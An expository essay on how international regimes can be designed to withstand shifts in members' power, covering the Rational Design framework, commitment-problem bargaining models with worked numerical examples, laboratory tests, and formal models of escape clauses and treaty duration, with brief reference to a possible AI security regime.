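# How international regimes can be designed to survive shifts in their members' power

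## Regimes, shifts in power and four ways to build in change

An international regime is a set of rules that states have agreed on for one matter, such as tariffs, fisheries or nuclear arms, with or without an organization to run it. When states write the rules, one state often has more to offer and more to withhold than the others, so they accept terms that suit that state. The regime's founder is the state whose power did most to set the original terms.

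A power shift is a lasting change in the members' relative capability. It also changes each member's outside option, which is what that member would get if it left or the regime ended. As a rising member's outside option improves, terms it once accepted gladly begin to look like a bad deal. The founder, meanwhile, may still be burdened by duties it took on when it was much stronger than the other members.

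The United Nations Security Council is a familiar example of an institution whose terms did not change as power shifted. Half a century after the UN's founding, Japan and Germany still had only modest roles in the Council. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) traced this to a decision of 1944–45 that left the two countries off the Council and that they have never been able to reverse. (A new permanent seat needs the consent of the five states that already hold one.) *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), the closing article of the same project, argued more generally that long-standing institutions are likely to give rising powers less voice, and former powers more, than a new institution would. Governments considering an AI security regime, meaning an agreement among states to limit, monitor or jointly carry out dangerous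 AI development, face the same problem if the state that leads at the signing may not lead ten years later.

### The four features

Negotiators can try to provide for such change in advance. An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving the regime, if it meets stated conditions or gives something up in return. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty that grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO), had such a clause. It allowed a government facing a sudden surge of steel imports to protect its producers for a while, and the rest of the agreement stayed in force.

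A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. International commodity agreements, for example, typically run for five to seven years, after which the parties must negotiate again. A review provision is weaker because it obliges the parties to reconsider the terms at set times or after set events, but the agreement stays in force even if they change nothing. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson, 2010) follows the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Article 9.1 of the protocol is a review provision that calls for reviews in the light of the best available science.

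An updating vote weight is a share of votes that the members recalculate from a measure such as output, use, population or contribution. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank give more votes to the larger economies, which supply their capital, but these weights follow a power shift only as far as the members recalculate them. A member's vote share can also differ from its voting power, which is how often its vote decides the outcome. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes under simple majority rule, any two of them can win, so the smallest has as much voting power as the others.

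Flexible membership rules let states join, leave or change tier without renegotiating the whole agreement. The WTO admits states that bring their main economic rules into line with its own, and it allows some categories of state to phase the changes in. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave for good, usually after a notice period. Article 27 of the Kyoto Protocol, for example, requires one year's notice.

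### The Rational Design framework

Rational Design, a project that Koremenos and colleagues organized as a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, offers a way to explain why states choose one of these features over another, or none. It assumes that states deliberately design institutions to advance their own goals, that future gains are large enough to sustain cooperation, that negotiating takes time and resources, and that states dislike risk. It defines institutions as "explicit arrangements, negotiated among international actors, that prescribe, proscribe, and/or authorize behavior". Critics soon pointed out that this is narrower than most definitions of a regime.

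In this scheme, institutions vary along five dimensions. Membership is who belongs, and scope is which issues the rules cover. Centralization is how far a single body performs important tasks such as collecting information or judging disputes. Control is how members make collective decisions, mainly through voting rules, and it includes vote weights. Flexibility is how the rules accommodate new circumstances, and it includes escape clauses and dates.

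Four variables are supposed to explain the differences. A distribution problem exists when several agreements would work and the parties disagree over which to choose. Canada and the United States, for example, may know how many salmon their fleets will catch but still disagree over each country's share. An enforcement problem is more severe when the parties have stronger incentives to cheat. The third variable, number, covers both how many actors matter to the issue and how unequal they are. The fourth, uncertainty, can be about what others are doing, what they want, or "the state of the world", meaning the consequences of actions and agreements.

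Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by the minimum discount factor that cooperation requires. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of benefit next year is worth to a state today. In a textbook repeated game, a member gets R a year while everyone complies, T in a year when it cheats, and P a year once cooperation has collapsed for good, with T > R > P. Complying is worthwhile if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the member has to value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. P is the member's outside option. If a power shift raises P from 1 to 2, the threshold rises to two thirds, even though the agreement has not changed. At P = 3 the threshold reaches 1, which is too high for a member that discounts the future at all.

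The project centers on sixteen conjectures that link the variables to the dimensions. The table lists the nine that concern membership, control and flexibility in their original wording, with the number of case studies in the volume that found evidence for or against each.

| Conjecture | For | For, with reservations | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem | 0 | 0 | 3 |
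| Restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusive membership increases with the severity of the distribution problem | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual control decreases as number increases | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetry of control increases with asymmetry among contributors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual control (to block undesirable outcomes) increases with uncertainty about the state of the world | 2 | 0 | 0 |
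| Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Flexibility decreases with number | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The flexibility conjectures assume that states keep a right to adjust an agreement when they cannot foresee how it will turn out, because they fear being stuck with it. For its first thirty years, the Antarctic Treaty could be changed only by unanimous consent. After that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule, and by then they knew much more about the treaty's benefits and drawbacks. Flexibility also eases distribution problems, because states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. But each renegotiation lets members hold out for a larger share, and bargaining increases with the number of members. Commodity agreements among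 forty or so countries come up for renegotiation far less often than monetary agreements among the G-7. Larger groups may do better with an escape clause and a central body to watch for abuse of it. The number of members may make little difference to withdrawal clauses, however.

Of the conjectures about control, the one about contributors matters most for power shifts. States that pay more, or whose conduct an institution cannot do without, demand more say, and the others grant it to keep them in. The Security Council's permanent members got their vetoes this way. During the Bretton Woods talks that set up the IMF, American negotiators held the maximum contribution down to what Congress would authorize, so that no other state could acquire a larger vote. If votes follow contributions at the founding, they ought to move again when contributions do. But according to the conjecture about uncertainty,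 states that fear an unknown future want power to block decisions, and a founder with a veto can also use it against a later redistribution of votes.

The membership conjectures recommend strict entry conditions for enforcement problems and wide membership for distribution problems. Strict conditions, such as NATO's political and military requirements, keep out states that would join only to free-ride, because such states are unwilling to meet them. A wider membership makes each state less anxious about how it fares against any one other, and gives it more partners to trade concessions with. Koremenos and colleagues admit that the two recommendations conflict when an issue has both a severe enforcement problem and a severe distribution problem.

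### Adapting to shocks and changing the terms

Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets members respond to unexpected shocks or special domestic problems, for example through escape clauses, while keeping the existing arrangements. Transformative flexibility lets members change the arrangements themselves, through clauses that permit renegotiation or sunset provisions that require it. GATT had no expiry date, but its periodic rounds of negotiation served much the same purpose as such provisions and eventually led to the WTO.

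Adaptive flexibility is of limited use against a power shift, which is lasting by definition. An escape clause may help a declining founder through a recession, but a founder that has to invoke it every year has in effect revised the treaty without anyone else's agreement.

Thompson proposes that states have reason to seek transformative flexibility when uncertainty affects all members alike, as basic doubt about climate science does, and adaptive flexibility when it affects some more than others. He adds a third category, means flexibility, which fixes the target but lets states choose how to meet it. Under Kyoto, an industrialized state could cut emissions at home, plant forests, fund projects abroad or buy credits from other states. Power shifts don't fit his rule well. They affect members unequally, which should call for adaptive flexibility, but they aren't temporary. Means flexibility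 may help a little more than an escape clause here, because a member can keep changing its methods indefinitely, but it still has to meet the target set when the regime was founded.

### Critics and replies

By the organizers' own count, nearly 70 percent of the volume's findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them. The conjectures about flexibility did best. The conjecture that states restrict membership to deal with cheating clearly failed, since all three relevant case studies contradicted it. Koremenos and colleagues accepted the result and noted that states rarely expel members. A treaty to stop one country's factories from polluting another's river would also be useless if it excluded the polluter.

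Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, was less impressed by the count. Nine of the sixteen conjectures had come up in no more than two case studies, and many contributors recorded only that uncertainty or a distribution problem was present, not how much of it there was. This proves little about uncertainty, because world politics always involves some. He also thought the definition of institutions was too narrow, because it leaves out implicit understandings, rules that create new actors and powers, and arrangements that a strong state imposes. *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), a reply in *International Organization*, defended these limits as deliberate. It argued that the project covered explicit and observable arrangements, and that a shared theory made its case studies worth more together than singly. That is a fair defence for a question about treaty clauses,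 because drafters can write only explicit ones. Leaving out imposed rules is harder to justify when the subject is how founders use their power.

Duffield's more serious complaint, for our purposes, is that the list of variables omits power. Koremenos and colleagues had left it out because they found no compelling formal results to build on. They argued that the omission need not bias their findings, since power had no obvious correlation with the variables they included, and said others could add it. Duffield answered that power influences how much states mind a rival's gains and how badly they suffer when a rival cheats, so it directly affects distribution and enforcement problems. He seems to be right, since changing only the outside option in the small calculation above turned a mild enforcement problem into a hopeless one.

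Wendt (2001), an outside critic, objected in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* that the project never tested its explanations against rival ones or deeper causes, and that explaining past designs is different from knowing how to design real institutions. The project also assumed that states know the possible outcomes and the odds of each, when they may face outcomes that nobody has listed. Koremenos and colleagues conceded this last point. They answered his main objection by saying that no theory can be checked against choices that states haven't yet made, and that features such as flexibility exist to cope with the unforeseen. Wendt had also suggested that states prefer rigid rules where moral norms dominate, as in human rights. Koremenos and colleagues replied that in a random sample of 149 agreements, 24 percent of the human rights agreements had escape clauses, against 5.4 percent of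 the economic ones.

Thompson raised a problem of evidence that neither exchange had settled. Nearly every treaty has some flexible feature, so finding flexibility alongside uncertainty does not show that negotiators chose flexibility because of the uncertainty. Showing that requires looking at what they asked for and why, which Thompson did for two periods of the climate regime. Up to 1997 the theory held up well, since officials in several capitals explicitly recommended flexibility as a response to uncertain science and costs. In the talks of 2000 and 2001 the regime became more flexible, but mainly because some governments wanted cheaper obligations and had the leverage to get them.

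Russia's leverage came from a clause that let Kyoto enter into force only if the industrialized states that ratified it accounted for 55 percent of that group's emissions. The United States, with 36.1 percent, pulled out in March 2001. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could then block the treaty alone, because the remaining states accounted for only 46.5 percent. It threatened not to ratify, and its yearly allowance for carbon absorbed by managed forests rose from 17.6 to 33 million tons. Koremenos and colleagues had pointed out in 2001 that they framed their conjectures before the case studies began, which answers the suspicion that they fitted their theory to the data. It doesn't answer Thompson, whose evidence from the second date shows that the predicted outcome arose largely from a different cause.

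### What "stable" means

Survival alone is a poor test of a regime. Koremenos and colleagues describe a paradox: institutions are useful because members can count on them not to change easily, but that same resistance to change lets pressure build as outside conditions shift. Here, a regime is stable when its members stay, comply, and can change the terms without a breakdown. The UN has kept its members, but Japan and Germany have been unable to change which states hold permanent seats on the Security Council. Kyoto lost its largest emitter, and the remaining states saved the treaty by changing its terms, but the average cut shrank from 5.2 percent below 1990 levels to about 2 percent. Compliance is easy when a treaty requires little, so it also matters how much the terms still require after each change.

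A member that expects to be stronger later may be unable to convince the others that it will keep to today's terms. Theorists call this a commitment problem. It also applies to any clause that says how the terms may change, because such a clause is itself a promise.

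## Bargaining theory: when a fading lead rules out a lasting agreement

Scholars developed the theory of commitment problems mainly to explain war. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should always leave each of them better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents don't, and have an incentive to misrepresent them. Another is that both sides can see a good settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it. A power shift can cause this distrust even when neither side is hostile.

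In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in every period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. Once the rising state is stronger, it demands more because its opponent will accept worse terms. The declining state foresees this. If even a full concession by the rising state today wouldn't make up for the later losses, the declining state fights while its chances are still good. Let q1 be the rising state's chance of winning now, q2 its chance from the next period on, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ the discount factor. The declining state fights if δq2 − q1 > c(1−δ)². It does so even though neither state is mistaken about anything and it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it wants to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later.

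Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have harmed Austria-Hungary without attacking it, by pushing harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but it would have been tempted to break that promise once it was strong enough to make Austria-Hungary give way. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself.

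Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over territory that makes its holder stronger. It also appears outside interstate war, in models of coups, civil wars and bureaucratic politics. The parties must share a stream of benefits and be unable to bind themselves to future divisions of it. Each must be able to use some form of power to lock in a share, though doing so destroys part of the benefits, and the share each could lock in must change over time. Bargaining then breaks down if the amount the rising party could lock in grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total benefits after each party receives as much as it could lock in.

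### A two-period example

A version with only two periods can be worked out by hand. The numbers below are illustrative. A founder and a rising member divide a prize worth 1 in each period. Both know all the numbers, care only about their own expected totals, and value the two periods equally. In a breakdown, the agreement ends and they contest the prize by other means, such as an arms race, a trade war or force. The founder would win a breakdown with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second, and p2 is lower than p1 whatever the two agree. A breakdown destroys a fraction d of the prize in each remaining period, and the winner keeps the rest. If they reach the second period without a breakdown, the rising member makes a final offer.

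A breakdown in the first period is worth 2·p1·(1−d) to the founder. If the founder waits until the second period, a breakdown is worth only p2·(1−d), so the rising member will then offer exactly that. In the first period, the rising member can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. An agreement is therefore worth at most 1 + p2·(1−d) to the founder, and agreement is impossible if 2·p1·(1−d) is larger.

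If p1 = 0.8, p2 = 0.3 and d = 0.15, the founder gets 1.36 from breakdown and at most 1.255 from agreement, so it chooses breakdown. The rising member gets 0.34, which brings their combined total to 1.70 out of a possible 2. Both would do better if the founder took all of the first prize and half of the second, for totals of 1.5 and 0.5. But in the second period the rising member could get 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 from a breakdown, so it would not accept 0.5.

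Suppose that the agreement guarantees the founder a later share, for example through a veto over any change in the terms. The rising member will stay as long as it keeps at least 0.595, so the founder's share can rise to d + p2·(1−d) = 0.405. That lifts the founder's total to 1.405, which is more than 1.36, so the bargain can hold. Even a dominant state loses something by leaving, and a guarantee is credible up to the size of that loss. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes a rising state's guarantee as worthless once that state is dominant.

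With p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the founder loses more power and a breakdown does less damage, so no guarantee is large enough.

| | p1 = 0.8, p2 = 0.3, d = 0.15 | p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.2, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's total from a breakdown now | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Its best total from agreement, no guarantee | 1.255 | 1.18 |
| Largest later share the rising member would respect | 0.405 | 0.28 |
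| Founder's best total with that share guaranteed | 1.405 | 1.28 |
| Smallest d at which the best guarantee would be enough | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Smallest d at which no guarantee would be needed | 0.23 | 0.375 |

The guarantee has the same effect as letting the founder make the last offer. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands, so it gets the whole gain from avoiding a breakdown. In Powell's treatment of the same problem, the declining state makes the offers and gets that gain instead. With two periods and no discounting, Powell's general condition becomes 2·p1·(1−d) > 1 + d + p2·(1−d). When it holds, no guarantee can make the agreement last.

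Even in the first example, the rescue works only under narrow conditions. The founder needs a later share of at least 0.36 and can't have more than 0.405. A veto secures that share only if the rising member has to choose between the old terms and leaving. The rising member could instead threaten to leave unless the founder accepts less, and the founder has good reason to give way, because a breakdown at that point would leave it with only 0.255. If they split the saving from avoiding a breakdown evenly, the founder gets 0.33, for a total of 1.33. That isn't enough, because it needs at least 70 percent of the saving. A wrong forecast can also break the agreement. If p2 turns out to be 0.2 instead of 0.3, the largest share that the rising member would respect falls to 0.32, and a founder that used its veto to insist on 0.405 would drive the other member out.

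The problem arises mostly from the assumption that the winner of a breakdown keeps its winnings permanently. Suppose instead that the two would have to fight over the second prize again. The founder's total from a breakdown is then 0.68 + 0.255 = 0.935 in the first example, well below the 1.255 it can get from agreement. Under this assumption the founder would always prefer agreement, because the rising member can offer it all of today's prize, which is more than it could expect to win today from a breakdown. Permanent winnings may be a better assumption for conquered territory than for tariff disputes, which a government may win one year and face again the next. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. The strength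 of that argument depends on whether the first state to develop it could make its advantage permanent.

### Longer agreements

If the first example is extended to a third period, with the founder's chances staying at 0.3, a guarantee can no longer save the agreement. A breakdown is now worth 3 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 2.04 to the founder, while an agreement with the best possible guarantee is worth 1 + 0.405 + 0.405 = 1.81. The rising member can compensate the founder only in the one period when the founder is strong, and that compensation must now cover two periods of weakness instead of one.

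When the future is endless and the states are very patient, Powell's condition is simply that bargaining fails if the one-period fall in the founder's chances, multiplied by (1−d), exceeds d. If a breakdown destroys 15 percent of the prize (d = 0.15), the limit is a fall of about 18 percentage points in one period. A sudden drop from 0.8 to 0.3 far exceeds that limit, but the same drop spread evenly over three periods is about 17 points per period, just under it. A slow decline is much easier to bargain over than a fast one, even if the founder ends up equally weak.

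A long future can also delay an agreement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it. In his model, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. Once they settle, they play the repeated game described earlier, in which a long future makes the deal easier to enforce. But a long future also gives each state more to gain from its preferred deal and makes a short delay matter less, so both hold out for longer.

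The expected delay before the states agree is (x−y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x−y)]). Here x and y are the two possible deals, measured by what they give the first state, c1 and c2 are the yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the discount rate, which is small when states care a lot about the future. Fearon gives an example with x−y = 1, both costs at 5 and r at 10 percent. The expected delay is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. If r falls to 5 percent, the expected delay doubles and the chance of settling within a year drops to about 39 percent.

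This result gives a reason for the claim by Koremenos and colleagues that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them longer. The result also holds when the gains from cooperation last only for a fixed time. Central banks that agree to prop up a currency for a few months have less reason to hold out for better terms than governments writing a lasting arms treaty. Limiting an agreement's duration is thus one possible remedy for both the bargaining problem and the commitment problem.

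The result depends on strong assumptions, which Fearon acknowledged. The states can choose between only two deals. If they could offer any compromise and each knew how much delay would hurt the other, they would agree at once in standard models. If they didn't know this, long delays could return, because a state can hold out to show that delay hurts it little. Fearon also assumes that the states' strength stays the same while they bargain. A state that expected to grow stronger would presumably have another reason to wait.

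### A laboratory test

Researchers can seldom measure how far ahead political leaders look, which makes these predictions hard to check against history. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's 1995 model on 72 students, 36 in each of two treatments. The students played in anonymous pairs, and in every period player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1 with player B. If B rejected an offer, each player lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one, so B was the declining side.

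The two treatments differed only in the chance that the game would continue after each period, which was 0.7 in the long game and 0.3 in the short game. This chance serves as the discount factor. In the long game, the left side of Fearon's inequality is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should reject any first offer. In the short game, B should accept an offer of 0.73.

Each student played every other student in the session once, and then they repeated the whole set of games. In the second set, B players rejected 63 percent of first-period offers in the long game and 51 percent in the short one. This difference is in the predicted direction but statistically weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). It was much clearer among generous offers of 0.7 or more, of which B players rejected 61 percent in the long game and 35 percent in the short one (p < 0.01). In the first set, the overall rejection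 rates had been almost the same, at 54 and 55 percent. Tingley thinks the students had to learn the game first.

The theory correctly predicted that students would refuse more offers in the long game, but its predicted refusal rates were far off. Students accepted more than a third of the offers that the theory says they should have refused in the long game. In the short game they refused about half, partly because the offers were too low, averaging 0.63 in the second set. A simpler explanation for some of the gap between the games is that the 0.2 cost of rejection was a smaller share of a player's expected earnings in the long game. Still, Tingley had picked numbers for which the theory predicts no breakdown if the game lasts exactly two periods, so the experiment supports the idea that length can make a manageable power shift unmanageable.

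Tingley varied the length of the game but not the size of the power shift, and he included no vetoes, guaranteed shares or expiry dates. His results therefore bear only on the problem, and he left the remedies for later experiments. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two more laboratory experiments on changes in bargaining power, in which the researchers also measured players' skin conductance. The results again supported the basic prediction that people reject offers when they expect the other side to grow stronger.

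### Three views of what happens when the founder declines

Scholars have long disagreed about whether international rules can outlast the power behind them, and the two-period example helps show where they differ. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argued that a state that comes out of a major war with a great lead should use it to build lasting institutions. The state accepts limits on its power, weaker states accept its order in return, and the rules keep protecting its interests after its lead has faded. He compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and thought the 1945 settlement went furthest in this direction.

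Ikenberry drops the example's assumption that the rising member can dictate terms in the second period. Instead, the institution keeps the founder's later share above 0.255. He also expects leaving to do more damage as governments build their policies around the institution, so d rises over time. Both changes favor agreement. But he also expects the founder to show restraint while it is strong, and the example leaves little room for that. Even with the largest possible guarantee, the founder needs at least 0.955 of today's prize, so it would prefer a breakdown to giving up more than 4.5 percent. If a breakdown destroyed 30 percent of the prize instead of 15, the founder would need only about 0.61 today. Ikenberry's bargain is plausible among states that would lose a great deal by breaking with one another, and much less so among rivals that wouldn't.

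Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), thought that regimes could survive their founder's decline because members still find them useful. A regime supplies information, makes cheating easier to detect and saves governments from negotiating every issue from scratch. It is also easier to maintain than to replace. In the example, these benefits mean a larger d, the share of the prize that a breakdown destroys. With the second set of numbers, where no guarantee was enough, agreement becomes possible without any guarantee once d reaches 37.5 percent.

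A regime can survive because it is useful, even as the founder's share of the benefits shrinks. At d = 0.4, with p2 = 0.2, the rising member needs to offer the founder only 0.12 of the second prize, because the founder too has more to lose from a breakdown. Keohane wrote mainly about trade, money and oil, where one side can rarely settle a dispute for good. His argument is strongest there because the commitment problem disappears when a breakdown settles nothing beyond the present.

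Fearon's 1998 article adds a reason for caution about both books. States don't bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so the regimes scholars can study are mostly ones whose enforcement looked manageable from the start. These exclude the cases in which a fading lead prevented any agreement.

John Mearsheimer took the opposite view in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95), arguing that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do, especially in security. His view corresponds to the example without a guarantee, in which the rising member gets new terms or leaves when power shifts, and the founder's later share is whatever it could have won by fighting. Mearsheimer also stressed that states worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more today may use the difference against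 them later. In the example, p2 would then depend on the agreement itself. If signing it lowered the founder's later chances from 0.3 to 0.2, even the best guarantee would bring the founder's total to only 1.32, too little to save the agreement.

This is partly true, since a founder's guarantee can't exceed what the rising member would lose by leaving. But Mearsheimer's claim that institutions have almost no effect of their own is hard to reconcile with Japan's and Germany's failure to obtain permanent seats on the Security Council, or with the concessions Russia won through Kyoto's rule on entry into force. His worry about relative gains also has limited support. Fearon looked at studies of trade disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan, and found only slim evidence that governments feared military threats or economic extortion by a partner that had gained more. They seemed mostly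 to be bargaining for a better deal.

None of those cases tests Mearsheimer's view among military rivals, where it is most plausible. Even there, states can sometimes ease the same worry through an agreement that changes the power shift itself. Fearon noted that a rising state may have reason to give up part of its new strength, if it can do so reliably, because that removes the motive for attacking it. European powers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes did this when they let their rivals take compensating territory. In the first example, terms that kept the founder's later chances at 0.43 instead of 0.3 would make agreement possible without any veto or guaranteed share.

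## Formal models of escape clauses, limited duration and staged membership

Even if a founder and a rising member can find a bargain that both accept, they still have to choose terms that will suit them later. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of that choice. In most of these models, states know when they sign that something will change but don't know what, and they choose an escape clause, an expiry date or an entry rule accordingly.

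### What an escape should cost

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model two identical countries that trade a single good. Each government cares about its consumers, who gain from low trade barriers, and about its own firm, which wants high barriers at home and low ones abroad. The firm's political influence varies from year to year with factors such as import surges, new technology and changes in campaign finance. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or how much either will face in later years.

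A government's temptation is what it would gain this year by raising its barriers while the other country kept to the agreement. Without an escape clause, the two governments play the repeated game described earlier, in which one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. They comply every year only if δ > M/(G+M), where M is the largest possible temptation and G is the yearly gain from cooperation compared with a breakdown.

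Suppose the temptation is 4 in nine years out of ten and 30 in the tenth, and G is 5 (the numbers are invented). If every year were ordinary, any δ above 4/9, or about 0.44, would sustain cooperation. The crisis years raise the threshold to 30/35, or about 0.86. If two governments each have a δ of 5/6, about 0.83, the future of the regime is worth 5 × (5/6)/(1/6) = 25 to each, so either will cheat when the temptation reaches 30. If crises strike the two countries independently, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 88 percent.

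An escape clause adds another option. A government can raise its barriers for the year, openly pay a price and then go back to complying, and the other government doesn't retaliate. The table shows the value of each option at three prices, assuming the future is worth 25 to a government that complies or pays.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year: comply / escape / cheat | Crisis year: comply / escape / cheat | What the government does |
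|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 / 27 / 4 | 25 / 53 / 30 | Escapes every year |
| 12 | 25 / 17 / 4 | 25 / 43 / 30 | Complies in ordinary years, escapes in a crisis |
| 28 | 25 / 1 / 4 | 25 / 27 / 30 | Complies until the first crisis, then cheats |

The price of using the clause has to be above 4, or governments will use it all the time. It has to be below 30, or using the clause in a crisis will gain them nothing. It also has to be below 25, the value of staying in the regime, or a government in a crisis will cheat rather than pay. Rosendorff and Milner call this last limit K, the price at which a government is indifferent between paying to stay and cheating for good. A price of 12 meets all three conditions.

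The table simplifies their model in two ways. It fixes the value of staying in at 25, although that value depends on the price, because a lower price leads the partner to escape more often too. It also has only two levels of temptation, so a single price separates them perfectly. When pressure can take any level, a higher price prevents more of the doubtful escapes but penalizes a government more whenever it really needs to escape. In the model, the two governments agree on the price that gives them the highest joint value, or on K if that price is above K.

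No court has to enforce the penalty for using an escape clause, because a government would rather bear the penalty than lose its good standing. An international organization only has to confirm that the government has borne it and tell the other members.

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that cooperation can survive however little governments value the future, provided the penalty for using the escape clause is low enough. This result is weakened by their counting as cooperation any year in which a government escapes and accepts the penalty. Governments that care little about the future need a very low penalty, and with a penalty that low they will escape much of the time.

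Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. A state that can suspend the terms later has less reason to hold out for better ones at the start, which would shorten the delays in Fearon's model. This is plausible, but their model doesn't really test it, because its two countries are identical and so want the same penalty for using the clause, which leaves them nothing to bargain over. They note that a government that gives in easily to special interests would want a lower penalty than its partner, but they leave that bargain for later work.

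### Preventing abuse

Trade practice fits the idea that governments use an escape clause less when its conditions are more demanding. They invoked GATT's escape clause, Article XIX, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They had to show that imports were causing serious injury, and exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. Governments preferred the anti-dumping rules, which let them tax goods that foreign firms sold below "fair value" without compensating anyone, and used them more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. The negotiators who created the WTO tried to make the escape clause more attractive by barring retaliation for the first three years. Rosendorff and Milner count the burden of proof as one of the demanding conditions, along with compensation, so these figures can't show which of the two put governments off.

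Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, examines how drafters can give treaties the flexibility they need without inviting abuse, and he finds similar solutions in very different settings. American trade law shows how a condition can supplement a price. Under a 1974 act, a federal commission must find that imports have seriously injured an industry, or threaten to, before the president can grant protection. The protection lasts up to five years, with a possible extension of three. In the example, a price of 2 would be enough if only a government in a real crisis could pass such a test. But the test needs an investigator who can tell a crisis from an excuse, and whom the other members trust. A price of 12 requires no test or investigator, because a government wouldn't want to pay it in an ordinary year.

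Flexibility may also let states promise more in the first place. Baccini, Dür and Elsig, in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, find that deeper trade agreements tend to be more flexible, though the link is weaker for democracies.

Arms control treaties are an exception. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clause. Some arms treaties allowed withdrawal after notice or had fixed time limits, but Rosendorff and Milner found none that allowed a temporary suspension. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in this field because the public is less involved and the military often takes part in the negotiations. It may matter at least as much that the model assumes a member can return to where it was before the escape. A government can lift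 a tariff after a year, but it would still have any missiles it built during a year-long suspension of an arms treaty.

### How long the terms should last

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, pressure in one year has no bearing on pressure in the next, so new terms would have nothing lasting to correct, which fits their view that renegotiation is the most burdensome way to add flexibility. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, starts from a more durable kind of uncertainty. States don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them, and they can learn this only by living under it. The less they know at the start, the more they want a limited term, after which they can renegotiate with better information.

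Noise, by which Koremenos means variation in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause, is a reason to avoid short terms. Suppose a treaty gives one side 5 points a year more than the parties intended, while unrelated events typically push each year's result up or down by 10 points. The average over n years then has a standard error of 10/√n, so it takes 16 years for the bias to reach twice the standard error. If the noise were only 5 points, it would take four years. Parties that renegotiate much sooner may be correcting for luck. Koremenos applies her model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years.

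Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a limited term as insurance. She predicts that states will use one more often when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less often when it costs more. She reports that a random sample of agreements supports these predictions. Suppose, for example, that a permanent agreement will leave a member with either 20 or 80, with equal chances, and that renegotiation would bring it back to 50. If the member's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets, it values the permanent agreement the same as a certain 45, so it would give up as much as 5 for the right to renegotiate. If the possible outcomes were 2 and 98, it would give up as much as 18. A member indifferent to risk would give up nothing.

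When power is shifting, the length of an agreement's term depends mostly on how fast the members' positions change. A member's fair share here means what it could get if the parties bargained afresh today. If that share drifts 2 points a year from the member's actual share, and the member will tolerate a gap of 10 points, the parties must agree on new terms within five years. If the talks usually take two years, they need to begin by the end of the third year.

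Renegotiation costs, however, favor longer terms. Suppose each point of gap costs the members a combined 1 a year, and each renegotiation costs them 36. Under a term of T years the gap averages T points, so the total yearly cost is T + 36/T, which is lowest at six years. But the member would leave after five years, so they have to settle for a five-year term, which costs 12.2 a year instead of 12. If each renegotiation cost 100, they would prefer a ten-year term at 20 a year but would still have to accept the five-year one at 25. Higher renegotiation costs don't make the member willing to wait longer, unless it also has to share the costs of a breakdown.

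### When learning ends an agreement

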